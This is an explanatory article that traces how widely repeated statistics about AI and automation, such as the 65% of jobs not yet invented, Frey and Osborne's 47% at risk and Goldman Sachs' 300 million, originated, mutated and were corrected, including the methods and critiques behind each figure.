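# How viral claims about AI impacts spread, change and get corrected

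## How is a widely repeated AI statistic traced to its source?

Tracing a statistic about artificial intelligence (AI) means working back through its repetitions to the document where it first appeared, and noting where it changed on the way. Public debate about AI and automation relies on a fairly small set of numbers about the share of jobs that machines could do, how many workers a robot replaces, how many company projects fail, how much water and electricity a chatbot uses to answer, and the tests on which software outscores people. Journalists, consultants, ministers and international bodies repeat these numbers for years, usually taking them secondhand. Often the original source does not support the version in circulation.

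### Terms

A study's headline figure is the single number it becomes known for. The primary source is the document in which someone first produced that figure. A newspaper article or speech that only quotes the figure is not a primary source, even if the quote is accurate. A citation chain is the sequence of documents through which the claim passed from the primary source to the latest repeat, with each author relying on an earlier document. A mutation is a change in the claim's number, meaning, scope or certainty somewhere along the chain. It can happen without dishonesty, for example when an editor shortens a sentence to fit a headline.

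In claims about work, exposure is the degree to which a technology could do or aid a job's tasks, whether or not anyone uses it that way. Displacement is the loss of jobs or work because a technology took over the tasks. A translator may be highly exposed to AI and still fully employed. Labour economists treat the link between exposure and displacement as an open question. Michael Horrigan and Erik Vasilauskas, for example, ask which work activities are most susceptible to AI and then how employment has differed between occupations, according to the Upjohn Institute's *Horrigan returns to BLS to present AI and future of work research* (2026). The much-quoted figure of 47% of US jobs "at risk" measures exposure, though many people repeat it as a forecast of displacement.

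The denominator of a percentage is the group that the percentage is a share of. Thirty percent of tasks, 30% of workers and 30% of the large employers who answered a survey are different quantities, so nobody can check a percentage without knowing its denominator.

### Common mutations

Six changes recur often enough to be worth knowing in advance. All the sentences in the table are inventions.

| Mutation | Original | After repetition |
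|---|---|---|
| "Could" becomes "will" | AI could take over a fifth of bookkeeping work. | AI will take over a fifth of bookkeeping work. |
| A share of tasks becomes a share of jobs | Software can do 30% of the tasks in office jobs. | Software can do 30% of office jobs. |
| A ratio becomes an increase | Output was 120% of last year's level. | Output rose by 120%. |
| A local result becomes a national one | One in ten call-centre workers in Leeds lost work to a chatbot. | One in ten British call-centre workers lost work to a chatbot. |
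| A date appears | Half of delivery vans may one day drive themselves. | Half of delivery vans may drive themselves by 2035. |
| The qualifier disappears | By one rough estimate, 40% of translators use AI daily. | 40% of translators use AI daily. |

Most of these changes make a claim sound larger or more certain, but careless repetition can also make AI look weaker than it is. If a writer drops the year from "in 2023 the best model failed four questions in five", the sentence becomes a claim about AI in general and may be badly outdated.

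### The method

The procedure is simple, if sometimes slow:

1. Find the earliest dated use of the figure. This means searching for variants too (65%, "65 percent", "two-thirds"), because the number may have changed along with the words.
2. Open the document that this earliest user cited, and not the one that later writers credit.
3. Check that the figure is in it. If it is missing, the chain breaks there, and the search moves to whatever else the author might have read.
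4. If the figure is there, establish what its producers measured, on whom and when. A survey of opinions, a model's output and a count of actual jobs can all yield "65%".

The steps include checking that the cited document contains the figure, obvious as that sounds, because in the following case this check fails twice.

### The claim that 65% of children will work in jobs that don't exist yet

The best-known version appears in *The Future of Jobs* (2016), a report by the World Economic Forum, the foundation that runs the annual Davos meeting. The report states on page 3 that, "by one popular estimate", 65% of children then starting primary school would end up in types of job that did not yet exist. It repeats the claim on page 32, where it urges governments and businesses to rethink education.

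Most of that report rests on the Forum's survey of 371 companies, with more than 13 million employees in total, about how they expected jobs to change by 2020. The 65% figure did not come from the survey, which covered a period ending long before those children would leave school. But readers could easily mistake it for a finding because it appears in the introduction to a report based largely on survey data. In *The future of jobs*, the trade outlet People Matters printed the sentence in quotation marks as the Forum's own words, but dropped "by one popular estimate" and changed "65%" to "over 65 percent".

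The Forum's endnote names one source, "Shift Happens", a 2007 video about globalisation and technology. Karl Fisch made it as a presentation for fellow school staff, and Scott McLeod turned it into the version that went viral. Benjamin Doxtdator, a teacher in Brussels, compared the video with the Forum's text. He reports in *How 'Jobs That Don't Exist Yet' Shape Educational 'Reinvention'* (2018) that the video makes a substantially different claim, that the ten jobs most in demand in 2010 had not existed in 2004. It does not include the 65% figure or any share of children.

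So the Forum got the number somewhere else. Its sentence very probably comes, directly or through someone who repeated it, from *Now You See It*, a 2011 book on attention and learning by Cathy Davidson, then a professor at Duke University. Mommyish's *65% Of Kids Entering School This Year Will End Up In Jobs* quotes the book's key sentence, which opens with "By one estimate" and says that 65 percent of children entering grade school will "end up working in careers" that nobody has invented. The Forum's sentence has the same number, the same group of children, the same verb and nearly the same opening, although the Forum did not cite the book.

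The figure was spreading by 10 August 2011, eight days before the book came out, when the education news site EdSurge shared a *New York Times* essay by Virginia Heffernan that drew on Davidson's work. EdSurge's *21st century skills the 65% rule* (2011) already called the estimate a "rule". Wayne's *65 percent of near-future jobs not yet invented* quotes another early repeat, a ZDNet article that left out Davidson and credited the number directly to the US Department of Labor.

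That credit leads back to a footnote in which Davidson cited a Labor Department study, but Doxtdator found that the figure does not appear in the study. The Canadian education writer Downes identifies it as a 1999 report and notes that it contains and illustrates the general idea, though not the number. The U.S. Department of Labor's *Futurework* (1999), its report that year on the future of work, opens with newspaper want ads in which employers once sought typists and switchboard operators and now sought webmasters. Its closing chapter notes that technology creates some jobs and can make others obsolete. Its numerical projections are ordinary ones, such as a fall of 89,000 in manufacturing jobs between 1998 and 2008. A reader could conclude from the report that many future jobs would be new, but not that the share was 65%.

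Davidson gave a different account of the figure's origin in *65% of Future Jobs Haven't Been Invented Yet?*, a reply to the BBC written in 2017. Davidson said the number came from *Ready, Set, Done*, a 2007 book by the futurist Jim Carroll, whose citation led to an Australian website with examples of new occupations such as genetic counselling. When readers kept asking about the figure, Davidson tried to contact the study's authors and failed. The site had disappeared, and a new government had closed the Innovation Council of Australia. Davidson stopped using the figure in about 2012. The reply does not mention the Labor Department, so the discrepancy between the footnote and Davidson's recollection remains unexplained.

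The earliest dated use of the 65% figure in this chain is Carroll's 2007 book, and the chain ends at a web page that no longer exists. A study may once have existed, but without it nobody can tell what was counted, in which country or over what period, and there is no reason to prefer 65% to 40% or 80%.

The documents don't show that a Labor Department report estimated the 65% or that the World Economic Forum built on such an estimate, although the trade magazine i3 (2017) reported both.

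### An older idea without a number

The percentage goes back to a much older remark. *A Field Guide to "Jobs that Don't Exist Yet"* (Doxtdator, 2017) traces the video's version to a speech that Richard Riley, formerly Bill Clinton's education secretary, gave in South Carolina in August 2006. Fisch named the education speaker Ian Jukes as the source. Jukes had been in the audience and written the words down, and he later confirmed them to Doxtdator. Clinton had told young people much the same at a campaign stop in Birmingham in 1996. The earliest example Doxtdator found is from 28 October 1957, when Devereux Josephs, chairman of the New York Life Insurance Company, told a conference in Chicago, "Our young people will fill many jobs that do not now exist."

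Josephs's sentence is vague and almost certainly came true. The video's version is precise and dated, so anyone could have checked it in 2010. The 65% version gives a number but no deadline, because it concerns children starting school "today", which means a later date each time the claim is repeated. If the claim had kept its date, a first check would be possible in 2026, when the first-graders of 2011, the children Davidson wrote about, are around 21.

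Later repeats changed almost every other part of the claim. On the World Economic Forum's website, Shirley (2016) wrote of "more than half" of children. Eight months later, the World Economic Forum (2017) warned that as many as two-thirds of children starting primary school would leave education without the skills to get a job. This looks like the same statistic, changed from a prediction about new jobs to a much darker one about having no job. *The evolving landscape of career readiness*, a white paper by Conley and Seburn for the education company Pearson, presented the 65% as fact. An undated school handout, *Cool Jobs of the Future*, applied it to "two-thirds of graduates in 2025", adding a date and replacing small children with adults about to start work.

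### Could the figure be right anyway?

The BBC World Service tested whether the unsourced 65% figure might still be roughly correct in *Have 65% of Future Jobs Not Yet Been Invented?*, a nine-minute programme first broadcast on 26 May 2017. Its reporters interviewed Davidson and two other educators, Daisy Christodoulou and Andrew Old, and compared present job titles with past ones. According to Davidson, they found that perhaps a third of today's jobs are new, even on the most generous count.

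Downes objects that the BBC used about 600 official job titles, and that titles as broad as "software professionals" hide changes in the jobs they cover. Davidson guesses that close to 100% of jobs have changed in some way. A New York taxi driver who now drives for Uber, for example, still drives a car for hire, but under entirely different conditions. The objection weakens the BBC's figure of one-third, but it does not support the 65%, which comes with no definition of a new job. Without one, the percentage is meaningless, because the answer can be 33% or 100% depending on what counts as new.

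The closest thing to a real measurement is historical. Autor (2021), summarising research on US census occupations, reports that 63% of jobs in 2018 were in titles that had not been "invented" as of 1940. The closeness to 65% is a coincidence, and the figure covers 78 years. If new titles replace old ones at a constant rate, which is a crude assumption, the share of jobs still in old titles after *t* years is 0.37 raised to the power *t*/78. About 23% of jobs would then be new after twenty years and 40% after forty, which is closer to the BBC's rough result than to the viral claim. AI may well push the actual rate above the past one.

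Fortune (2026) reports that Bank of America's economists cited the backward-looking figure, that 60% of today's US jobs did not exist in 1940, to argue against an "Armageddon narrative" about AI. Speakers on education use almost the same percentage to alarm people about schools. The 1940 figure is decent evidence that new kinds of work appear over eight decades, but poor evidence on whether they would appear fast enough for someone whom AI displaces next year.

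### The 85% figure

After the BBC's check, Betsy DeVos, then US education secretary, told the *Wall Street Journal* that 65 percent of the jobs that new kindergartners would eventually fill did not exist yet. This changed the denominator from children to jobs. Because most people hold several jobs, every child could at some point work in a new occupation even if most of the jobs they held were old ones. DeVos used the figure to argue that schools had to change. Reporters at the education news site Chalkbeat looked for research behind it and found none (*To back up claim that schools must change, DeVos cites made-up statistic*). A department spokesperson responded that 65 percent "might be an underestimation" and cited a report from the computer maker Dell.

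The Dell figure is easier to trace. Dell Technologies' press release *Realizing 2030* (2017) says that "an estimated 85 percent" of the jobs in 2030 had not yet been invented. The report behind it came from the Institute for the Future, a nonprofit forecasting group, and a panel of 20 technology, business and academic experts, according to HuffPost Canada's *85% Of Jobs That Will Exist In 2030 Haven't Been Invented Yet* (2017), whose headline dropped "estimated". Chalkbeat adds that the experts met at a workshop and that the report gives no specific source for the number. The figure does appear in the primary source, but it is based on the opinion of a small group.

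It was also an implausible opinion. At the historical rate implied by Autor's figure, about 15% of the jobs of 2030 would have titles unknown in 2017, not 85%. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics projected that the occupations adding the most jobs between 2016 and 2026 would include software developers, but also nurses, home health aides, waiters and janitors. Dell also had a commercial interest in the message. IT World Canada's *85 per cent of jobs in 2030 haven't been invented yet* quotes a comment linking the 85% to how much help customers were going to need, and technology companies sell that help. This is a reason to ask how the number was calculated, though it does not make the number wrong.

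Repeats of the 85% figure show some of the same changes. In 2019 the US broadcaster VOA wrote "up to 85 percent", then conceded that nobody could predict an exact percentage. The European Union's Digital Skills and Jobs Platform carried a text saying that a Dell survey "corroborated" the forecast because 56% of business leaders thought schools should teach pupils how to learn, a view that has no bearing on how many occupations will be new. In April 2025 The Tribune's *85% of 2030 jobs yet to be invented amid rapid industry transformation* presented the forecast to Indian readers as news. The figure was still 85%, although eight of the forecast's thirteen years had passed.

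### Still in use in 2026

Critics repeatedly corrected the 65% claim in public. In 2020 EdSurge, which had passed on "the 65% rule" nine years earlier, published Amy Ahearn's *Forget 'Jobs of the Future.'* The article called the statistic untrue and noted that the World Economic Forum had helped spread it. Ahearn thought the claim also drew attention away from existing jobs that employers could not fill.

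To Vima's *65% of Today's Students Will Work in Jobs Yet to Exist* nonetheless listed the claim among the conclusions of World Futures Day 2025, an event held under UNESCO's auspices. On 27 August 2026, the Slovak news channel ta3 published *Až 65 percent detí bude pracovať v povolaniach, ktoré dnes ešte neexistujú*, which changes the figure to "up to 65 percent" and presents it beside a forecast of 170 million new jobs and 92 million lost ones. The article credits the figure to the World Economic Forum, which in 2016 had cited it only as a "popular estimate".

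In December 2026 the education blogger Pedro (2026), in *Which future should we prepare education for?*, still listed the idea that the jobs of tomorrow do not yet exist among the themes of books on educational myths. Carroll, whose book was Davidson's source for the 65%, had meanwhile revisited a 2016 remark that 80% of jobs might not exist "in the same form" within ten years. Carroll (2026), in *Monday Mining*, concedes that jobs vanished far more slowly than that, and that the qualifier proved a better prediction than the number, which made the headline. Carroll also writes that automation has displaced roughly 5 million jobs since 2025 "by some counts", without identifying those counts.

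## What did the claim that 47% of jobs are at risk measure?

Unlike the 65% figure, the 47% figure has a primary source that anyone can open. *The Future of Employment* (Frey and Osborne, 2013) estimated that about 47% of US employment was "at risk" of computerisation, the paper's term for automation by computer-controlled equipment. Carl Benedikt Frey, an economist, and Michael Osborne, a machine-learning researcher, released it as a working paper at Oxford University on 17 September 2013. The figure measures exposure, meaning the share of US jobs in occupations that a statistical model rated as probably fully automatable.

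### From 70 labels to one percentage

Frey and Osborne started from O\*NET, a US Labor Department database that describes the tasks and skills of each occupation. They worked with a group of machine-learning researchers, and drew on a workshop at Oxford's engineering department, to label 70 occupations as 1 if fully automatable and 0 if not. An occupation got a 1 only if they thought state-of-the-art equipment could do all of its tasks, assuming plenty of relevant data and some simplification of the work where necessary. They did not consider cost, and the NZ Herald later paraphrased their question as how much work technology could take over if the price of the tools were no obstacle.

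Thirty-seven of the 70 occupations got a 1, meaning automatable. They included cashiers, taxi drivers, dishwashers, paralegals, loan officers and accountants. Surgeons, judges, clergy, plumbers, waiters, and hunters and trappers were among those labelled not automatable. *Behind the headline number* (2019), a critique by the economists Coelli and Borland, gives the full list.

The next job was to extend the labels to the remaining 632 occupations. Frey and Osborne chose nine O\*NET ratings to represent three "bottlenecks", meaning kinds of work that they expected to stay hard to automate:

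- perception and manipulation: finger dexterity, manual dexterity, and work in cramped spaces
- creative intelligence: originality, and knowledge of the fine arts
- social intelligence: social perceptiveness, negotiation, persuasion, and caring for others

They then fitted a model to the 70 labelled occupations to find which combinations of the nine ratings went with a 1 and which with a 0. In simplified form, the model gives every occupation a score *f*, which can be any number, and converts it into a probability:

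$$P = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-f}}$$

A score of 0 gives a probability of 50%, and a score of 2 gives 88%. A Gaussian process, the method used to work out *f*, can represent cases where one rating matters only when another is high.

To check the model, Frey and Osborne fitted it to half of the 70 occupations, predicted the labels of the other half, and repeated this a hundred times with different halves. The model scored 0.894 on a measure called AUC, which is the chance that it ranks a randomly chosen automatable occupation above a randomly chosen non-automatable one. Guessing would score 0.5, so this is a good result, but it shows only that the labels follow a pattern in the ratings. If the labellers had consistently misjudged desk jobs, the model would have reproduced the mistake and scored just as well.

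Finally, Frey and Osborne classed occupations that scored 0.7 or above as high risk and those below 0.3 as low risk, then added up how many people worked in each group in 2010. The high-risk occupations held 47% of employment, the middle group 19% and the low-risk group 33%. The 47% includes all workers in an occupation that scored 0.71 but none in an occupation that scored 0.69.

The 47% figure depends heavily on the choice of 0.7 as the cut-off. Coelli and Borland repeated the calculation with other cut-offs. Their figure at 0.7 is slightly above 47% because they used data on employees only.

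| Cut-off for "high risk" | Share of US employees above it |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 64.2% |
| 0.6 | 59.7% |
| 0.7 | 48.2% |
| 0.8 | 42.6% |
| 0.9 | 31.2% |
| 0.95 | 16.7% |

The method gives no reason to choose a cutoff of 0.7 over 0.6 or 0.9. With the same labels and model, a different cutoff could have made the headline figure almost two-thirds or less than a third.

The labels are a bigger problem than the cut-off, because everything else depends on them. Coelli and Borland argue that the labellers knew machine learning much better than they knew the jobs. They gave accountants and auditors a 1, meaning automatable, although those workers' tasks in O\*NET include interviewing workers, advising management and designing record-keeping systems. The labellers also assumed that data was available, but getting it is part of many jobs. Of the 13 non-routine office and professional occupations labelled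 automatable, 12 rate average or above for "getting information".

Some of this criticism is now out of date. Coelli and Borland also thought that AI could not take over interpreting accounts, and language models now do much of that work. But the labels were about the technology of 2013, when no machine could do an auditor's whole job.

The results also conflict with the study's own theory. Frey and Osborne expected dexterity and cramped workplaces to protect a job from automation, but across all the occupations, jobs that rated higher on these measures tended to get higher probabilities of automation. The contradiction remained when Coelli and Borland tried simpler models, so they suspect the hand-labelling caused it.

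### Did the paper invite the misreading?

This calculation does not include a date at any point. The labels concerned existing equipment, and the model only extended them to more occupations. Any statement in the paper about when the jobs might go is therefore commentary on the result.

In a section on limitations, Frey and Osborne write, "We make no attempt to estimate how many jobs will actually be automated." They explain that the pace of automation will depend on wages, the price of equipment, regulation and public resistance, none of which they modelled. They repeat the disclaimer in their conclusions.

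Elsewhere the paper's wording is much looser, and it predicts what will happen, which goes well beyond what machines could do in principle. It describes the high-risk occupations as potentially automatable "over some unspecified number of years, perhaps a decade or two". The next sentence suggests reading the probabilities as "a rough timeline", with the high-risk occupations "likely to be substituted by computer capital relatively soon". The introduction says the paper will argue that "legal writing and truck driving will soon be automated".

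The "rough timeline" has no basis in the method. A probability of 0.95 is the model's estimate of the chance that an occupation belongs with the automatable ones, and it does not imply that the occupation will be automated sooner than one at 0.75. Frey and Osborne interpreted the clustering of most occupations near 0 or 1 as two waves of automation with a plateau between them. Coelli and Borland think the clustering is much more likely a by-product of the type of model and of labels that split almost evenly between 1 and 0.

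The paper is partly to blame for how it was reported. Journalists who wrote that 47% of jobs "will be lost" contradicted a plain sentence in it, but those who wrote "within twenty years" were repeating the paper's own timeframe without the word "perhaps". The abstract, which is all that many readers see, gives the 47% with no disclaimer.

Frey and Osborne could also have clarified this in the journal version, *The future of employment* (2016), which went online three years after the working paper, when the misreading was already common. But that version, as quoted by Coelli and Borland, still contains the "rough timeline".

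### From "automatable in principle" to "lost by the 2030s"

By May 2016 the number was familiar enough that Gavin Kelly, who ran the Resolution Trust, a British charity, called it the "killer fact" of the debate about robots in *Are the robots about to take all the jobs?* (2016). He described it accurately, as the share of jobs at risk over the next decade or two. Other writers described it inaccurately. Axios' *The anti-robot uprising is coming* (2018), for example, cited a study that "said AI could swallow 47% of U.S. jobs", which turns a technical possibility into a possible loss of jobs.

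The New Statesman wrote in 2020 that, according to Frey and Osborne, 47% of American jobs would be at risk "by the 2030s". Their 2013 paper had said "perhaps" a decade or two, which means 2023 to 2033. The magazine kept only the later end of that range and dropped the "perhaps". It also placed the risk itself in the future, although the paper's labels were about machines that already existed.

The last version appears in *Oops*, a 2022 rebuttal from the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a US think tank that generally favours automation. *Oops* claims the study had estimated that 47% of jobs "would likely be eliminated by technology over the next 20 years". By then "could" had become "likely", "automatable" had become "eliminated", and the loose time frame had become a deadline of about 2033. These changes all make the claim stronger, but they didn't necessarily happen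 along one citation chain, because some of these writers may have worked directly from the paper.

In a 2019 article about their critique for The Conversation, Coelli and Borland said that the distinction between what was feasible and what would happen was "almost entirely lost in the headlines". They admitted that the site had published such headlines too.

Osborne and Frey have tried to correct the record, though not always consistently. "Our study wasn't even a prediction," they wrote in *Automation and the future of work* (2018). They said that it estimated how exposed existing jobs were, and that they had given no timeline. That is a fair description of the calculation, but the claim about the timeline is hard to reconcile with their study, which offers "a rough timeline".

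Two years later Frey told the New Statesman that many people confused jobs at risk with jobs that will be automated, but he also called the study "the most methodologically solid prediction out there". In 2023 the Oxford Internet Institute, where Frey works, said in an announcement of new research that the two authors had "predicted" the 47%.

### Why others got 9% and 14%

The best-known rival figure, 9%, comes from *The Risk of Automation for Jobs in OECD Countries* (2016). The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, commissioned the paper from Arntz, Gregory and Zierahn, three economists at the ZEW research institute in Mannheim. They objected that technology takes over tasks, and that people with the same occupation often do different tasks, so they estimated a probability of automation for each worker instead of each occupation.

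For this they used PIAAC, an international survey of what adults do at work. The economists first gave each American in the survey Frey and Osborne's probabilities for all the occupations that matched the person's job code. There were usually several, because the survey's codes are broad. They then estimated how these probabilities varied with the person's tasks and with other facts such as education, income, sex and size of firm. They gave more weight to the probabilities that best fitted each person, and repeated the process until the weights settled. In the finished model, which gave each worker a single probability, only 9% of Americans had a probability of at least 70%. The average share across 21 countries was also 9%, ranging from 6% in Korea to 12% in Austria.

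An invented example shows how the share can fall so far. Suppose 100 people work as payroll clerks, an occupation with a 0.72 probability of automation. Frey and Osborne's method counts all 100 as high risk. Now suppose a survey finds that 20 of them process forms alone all day, while the other 80 also spend time sorting out problems with colleagues. A model gives the first 20 a probability of 0.92 and the other 80 a probability of 0.67. The average is still 0.72, but the number at high risk falls from 100 to 20 because the other 80 are now below the 0.7 cutoff.

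Arntz and colleagues give examples of such differences. Frey and Osborne put the risk of automation at 98% for bookkeeping clerks, but only 24% of these clerks do their job without either group work or face-to-face contact. They put it at 92% for retail salespeople, of whom only 4% work without either. Personal contact may not protect a job, though. Frey and Osborne had already pointed out that self-service tills had replaced many cashiers, even though cashiers deal with customers face to face.

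Coelli and Borland doubt that differences between workers in the same occupation account for most of the gap between 47% and 9%. They blame the survey, which sorts people into only 39 broad groups and covers a limited set of tasks. Suppose the 100 clerks all do identical work with a probability of 0.9, but the survey puts them in one group with 100 receptionists at 0.3 and has no question that separates the two. The model can only give all 200 people 0.6, and the number at high risk falls from 100 to zero. Imprecise data and real differences between workers both push the estimates towards the middle, so a count of people above 0.7 can't show which of them caused the drop.

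OECD researchers Nedelkoska and Quintini sought a more precise estimate in *Automation, skills use and training* (2018). They also scored individual workers from the PIAAC survey, but used finer occupation codes and measures closer to Frey and Osborne's bottlenecks. They found that 14% of jobs in 32 countries had a probability of automation above 70%, and another 32% had a probability between 50% and 70%. The 14% represents over 66 million workers, according to IZA World of Labor's *Developed economies less likely to lose jobs to automation than previously reported* (2018).

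| Estimate | What gets a probability | Share at high risk | US share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frey and Osborne | Each occupation | n/a (US only) | 47% |
| Arntz and colleagues | Each worker | 9% across 21 countries | 9% |
| Nedelkoska and Quintini | Each worker | 14% across 32 countries | 10% |

The 47% is best compared with the OECD's figure for the United States, which the New Statesman gives as 10%. People often compare it with the OECD's 14% instead, but that figure covers a different set of jobs.

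All three estimates rely on the same 70 labels, so they can't be used to check one another on what machines can do. Estimates for Germany allow a slightly better check. Arntz and colleagues got 12%, and they report that Dengler and Matthes got 15% with a different method. Brzeski and Burk got 59% by applying Frey and Osborne's occupation scores to German employment. This suggests that the occupation method overestimates the risk, though the two lower estimates could share a mistake.

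### Frey and Osborne's reply

Osborne and Frey answered both studies in their 2018 article. Their sharpest objection is to the Mannheim team's use of workers' personal characteristics. In that model, an accountant's job is less automatable if the accountant earns more, and a woman with a PhD who drives a taxi is safer from self-driving cars than a man who has driven one for decades. Osborne and Frey ask why automation should discriminate in this way. One possible defence is that higher pay within an occupation may reflect harder tasks that the survey missed, though this justifies including pay better than it justifies including sex. The OECD study left such variables out, which Osborne and Frey think may be why its figure is higher than the Mannheim team's.

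Frey and Osborne also doubt that jobs within an occupation vary enough to explain the gap. They argue that truck drivers do much the same work everywhere, and that the OECD had not published a breakdown by occupation to show otherwise. Frey told the New Statesman in 2020 that the breakdown was still missing. The OECD did not respond to the magazine in time for publication.

Even where tasks vary, employers can reorganise the work to suit the machine. Farm labourers in 1900 did different things on different soils, but nearly all farms in rich countries ended up with tractors. In a later paper, Frey and Osborne mention lamplighters, whose work disappeared although nobody built a robot to climb lampposts. Anyone who checked that job task by task would have judged it safe from automation. This seems to me the strongest point against the 9% estimate, because it applies however good the survey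 is.

Osborne and Frey also make a weaker argument, that their model predicts held-out labels more accurately than the OECD's simpler one. Better accuracy is a reason to prefer their model for guessing how the same group would have labelled other occupations, but the dispute is about whether the labels were right.

They also note that the OECD's median job had a 48% probability of automation, which does not sound reassuring. As the example of the invented clerks shows, only a small share of jobs can have a probability above 0.7 while a great many others fall just below it.

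Journalists and officials also misread the lower figures. Arntz and colleagues had warned that jobs at risk "must not be equated with actual or expected employment losses", because firms adopt technology slowly, workers switch tasks, and new technology also creates jobs. Yet the OECD (2018) presented the 14% of jobs that were highly automatable as jobs that might be lost, in a policy brief with the heading "only one in seven jobs may be lost to automation". Robotics and Automation News dropped the "may" in its headline, *OECD says automation will end 14 per cent of jobs* (2018), although it wrote in the first paragraph only that automation will "affect" those jobs.

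### The estimate against actual employment

Coelli and Borland accepted that the study did not forecast employment. They therefore used official figures for 701 occupations to test whether those with high probabilities had done worse than others in the United States between 2013 and 2018, rather than whether 47% of jobs had vanished.

Employment in high-risk occupations grew by about 7.4%, compared with 10.9% in other occupations, and a gap of that size could easily be chance (*p* = 0.15). The exact probabilities predicted growth somewhat better than the high-risk label. An occupation with a probability of 1 grew 6.6 percentage points less than one with a probability of 0, and this difference is unlikely to be chance (*p* = 0.006). But the probabilities explained only 2.4% of the differences in growth between occupations.

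They then added labour economists' older classification of jobs as routine or non-routine and manual or cognitive. On its own, it explained 8.2% of the differences. Adding Frey and Osborne's probabilities raised this to 8.4%, and their separate effect was no longer distinguishable from zero. Routine office and sales jobs had grown by only about 1%, while the other groups had grown by 11% to 12%. This is a fair criticism of Frey and Osborne, who had called the existing frameworks inadequate for technology that goes beyond routine tasks.

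Some occupations at high risk in the study grew sharply. The number of personal care aides, for example, rose from 1.14 million in 2013 to over 2 million in 2018.

ITIF's comparison is cruder but covers more years. It found that the number of insurance underwriters, which it names as the occupation at highest risk, grew by 16.4% between 2013 and the end of 2021. The number of recreational therapists, the occupation at lowest risk, fell by 8.9%. Two occupations out of 702 prove very little, because even if the risk scores weakly predicted job losses, some high-risk occupations would still grow and some low-risk ones would shrink.

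The more useful number is a correlation of 0.26 across occupations. ITIF's wording leaves the direction unclear, but its explanation shows that higher risk went with slightly worse employment. Squaring 0.26 gives about 0.07, so the risk scores would account for roughly 7% of the variation. The relationship is weak, but it is in the direction the study implied.

ITIF also mocked the study for rating fashion models as automatable. Within a year, Frey and Osborne could reply that companies were generating large numbers of digital models.

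Neither test can refute a claim about what is technically possible. An occupation can be fully automatable and still grow, because people are cheaper, the law requires them, or demand is rising faster than machines can replace workers. An ageing population, for example, needs more care aides whatever robots can do. An occupation can also shrink for reasons unrelated to technology, so falling employment would not have proved the study right. The tests do show that the scores were of little use for predicting which occupations would decline over five to eight years, which is what most people, including governments and central banks, wanted them for.

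A direct test would check, for each labelled occupation, whether any machine can do all its tasks. Frey and Osborne wrote in 2013 that the true answer "can be judged only once an occupation is computerised", at some indeterminate time. On that reading, events can prove a label right but never wrong. Only the "decade or two" gives the claim a deadline, which would be 2033 at the latest, and Frey and Osborne later disowned that timeframe.

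### What the authors have said since ChatGPT

In 2023, Frey and Osborne asked in *Generative AI and the Future of Work*, "did we underestimate the near-term scope of automation?" They noted that their 2013 paper had put journalists, scientists, software engineers, art directors and architects at low risk, and that GPT-4 was now writing both essays and code. The text of the 2013 paper had said that software engineers' work might soon be largely computerisable, even though its model rated them as low risk.

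They argued that the bottlenecks to automation had shifted but not disappeared. Dealing with people in person still protected a job, but dealing with them online no longer did. They thought AI could recombine existing styles but would not produce radical breakthroughs. Frey told Fortune (2023) that the technology suited "sequels rather than breakthroughs". They thought robots and vehicles still needed orderly surroundings, and they forecast that telemarketers, travel agents and call-centre operators would "vanish".

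In *Jobs will be automated, but not because of the latest Generative AI* (October 2023), Frey and Osborne restated the 47% figure as the share of jobs that "could be automated in principle", which is the best short version of the claim they have given. They also argued that generative AI was "not yet an automation technology", because a person had to prompt it and check its output.

That second judgement proved too cautious. The press had treated the two researchers as predicting mass automation, but they suspected that language models were already near their upper limit, because training data was running out, computing power was expensive and chips might soon stop improving at the old rate. Models have improved a great deal since then, and AI agents now carry out long pieces of work without a person prompting each step.

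Frey and Osborne had been too hasty about driving. Their 2013 study labelled taxi and bus drivers as replaceable with the equipment available at the time, but ten years later they reported that autonomous vehicles were still largely confined to places such as harbours, mines and warehouses. Mistakes in opposite directions can cancel out in a total, so even if about half of American jobs prove automatable by 2033, they could be quite different jobs from the ones the study included in its 47%.

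## What do the job-loss figures about generative AI measure?

Frey and Osborne's 47% estimate was about the machines of 2013. After OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, economists and computer scientists produced new estimates for generative AI, which produces text or images on request. Three of the most repeated figures measure exposure, as the 47% did, and a fourth is one executive's forecast. None of them counts lost jobs. Evidence on employment took longer because it requires years of payroll or hiring records. So far it mainly shows that employers in some countries hire fewer young people for exposed occupations, which is a narrower effect than the headlines described.

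### Goldman Sachs: 300 million jobs

In March 2023 Hatzius, Briggs and colleagues, economists at the investment bank Goldman Sachs, published *The Potentially Large Effects of Artificial Intelligence on Economic Growth*. Their headline estimate was that generative AI might expose "the equivalent of 300mn full-time jobs" worldwide to automation. "Equivalent" here means that they added up parts of jobs. If software can do a quarter of the work of each of four accountants, that counts as one full-time job, although all four may stay employed.

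The economists used O\*NET, the US database that Frey and Osborne had used, which sorts work into 39 activities. They classed 13 of these as exposed to AI, including processing information and scheduling work. They assumed that AI could do tasks up to level 4 on O\*NET's seven-point difficulty scale. Working out the interest cost of financing a new building is a level 4 task, and analysing the cost of medical care at every US hospital is a level 6 task. They also assumed that AI could not automate occupations with a lot of outdoor or physical work. They then estimated the share of the workload that AI could potentially take over in each of more than 900 occupations.

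The economists estimated that about two-thirds of US occupations were exposed to some degree of automation by AI, and that AI could do about a quarter of current US work. The share was 46% in office support and 6% in construction. They estimated that AI could do 18% of work worldwide, after adjusting for each country's mix of industries and assuming that AI would not automate farming in emerging economies.

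The 300 million figure is harder to reproduce. It is 18% of about 1.7 billion, only around half the number of people employed worldwide. The economists may have left out some countries or some kinds of work, but they don't explain in the text which workers they counted.

They tested their assumption about how difficult a task AI can do. Assuming a much less powerful AI cut the US share from 25% to 14%, but assuming a much more powerful one raised it only to 27%, because the model still counted only 13 activities and excluded physical work. AI has since become far better at hard tasks than the 2023 base case assumed. Allowing for that improvement barely changes the model's estimate, which is a reason to suspect that it now understates exposure.

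The figure in the report closest to a job-loss estimate is much less famous. The economists assumed, "for illustration", that AI would replace workers in jobs where it could do at least half of the work. Under that assumption, AI would replace 7% of US workers, help 63% and leave 30% unaffected. The economists expected most displaced workers to find other jobs eventually.

Within days, news reports had changed what the 300 million figure described. On 29 March 2023, the human-resources association SHRM wrote in *300 Million Jobs on AI Chopping Block?* that Goldman Sachs economists predicted 300 million jobs "could be eliminated", though it also mentioned job creation. Silicon Republic reported in *Generative AI could replace 300m jobs, Goldman Sachs predicts* that up to 300 million jobs "could be lost", and it misreported a quarter of current work as a quarter of current jobs.

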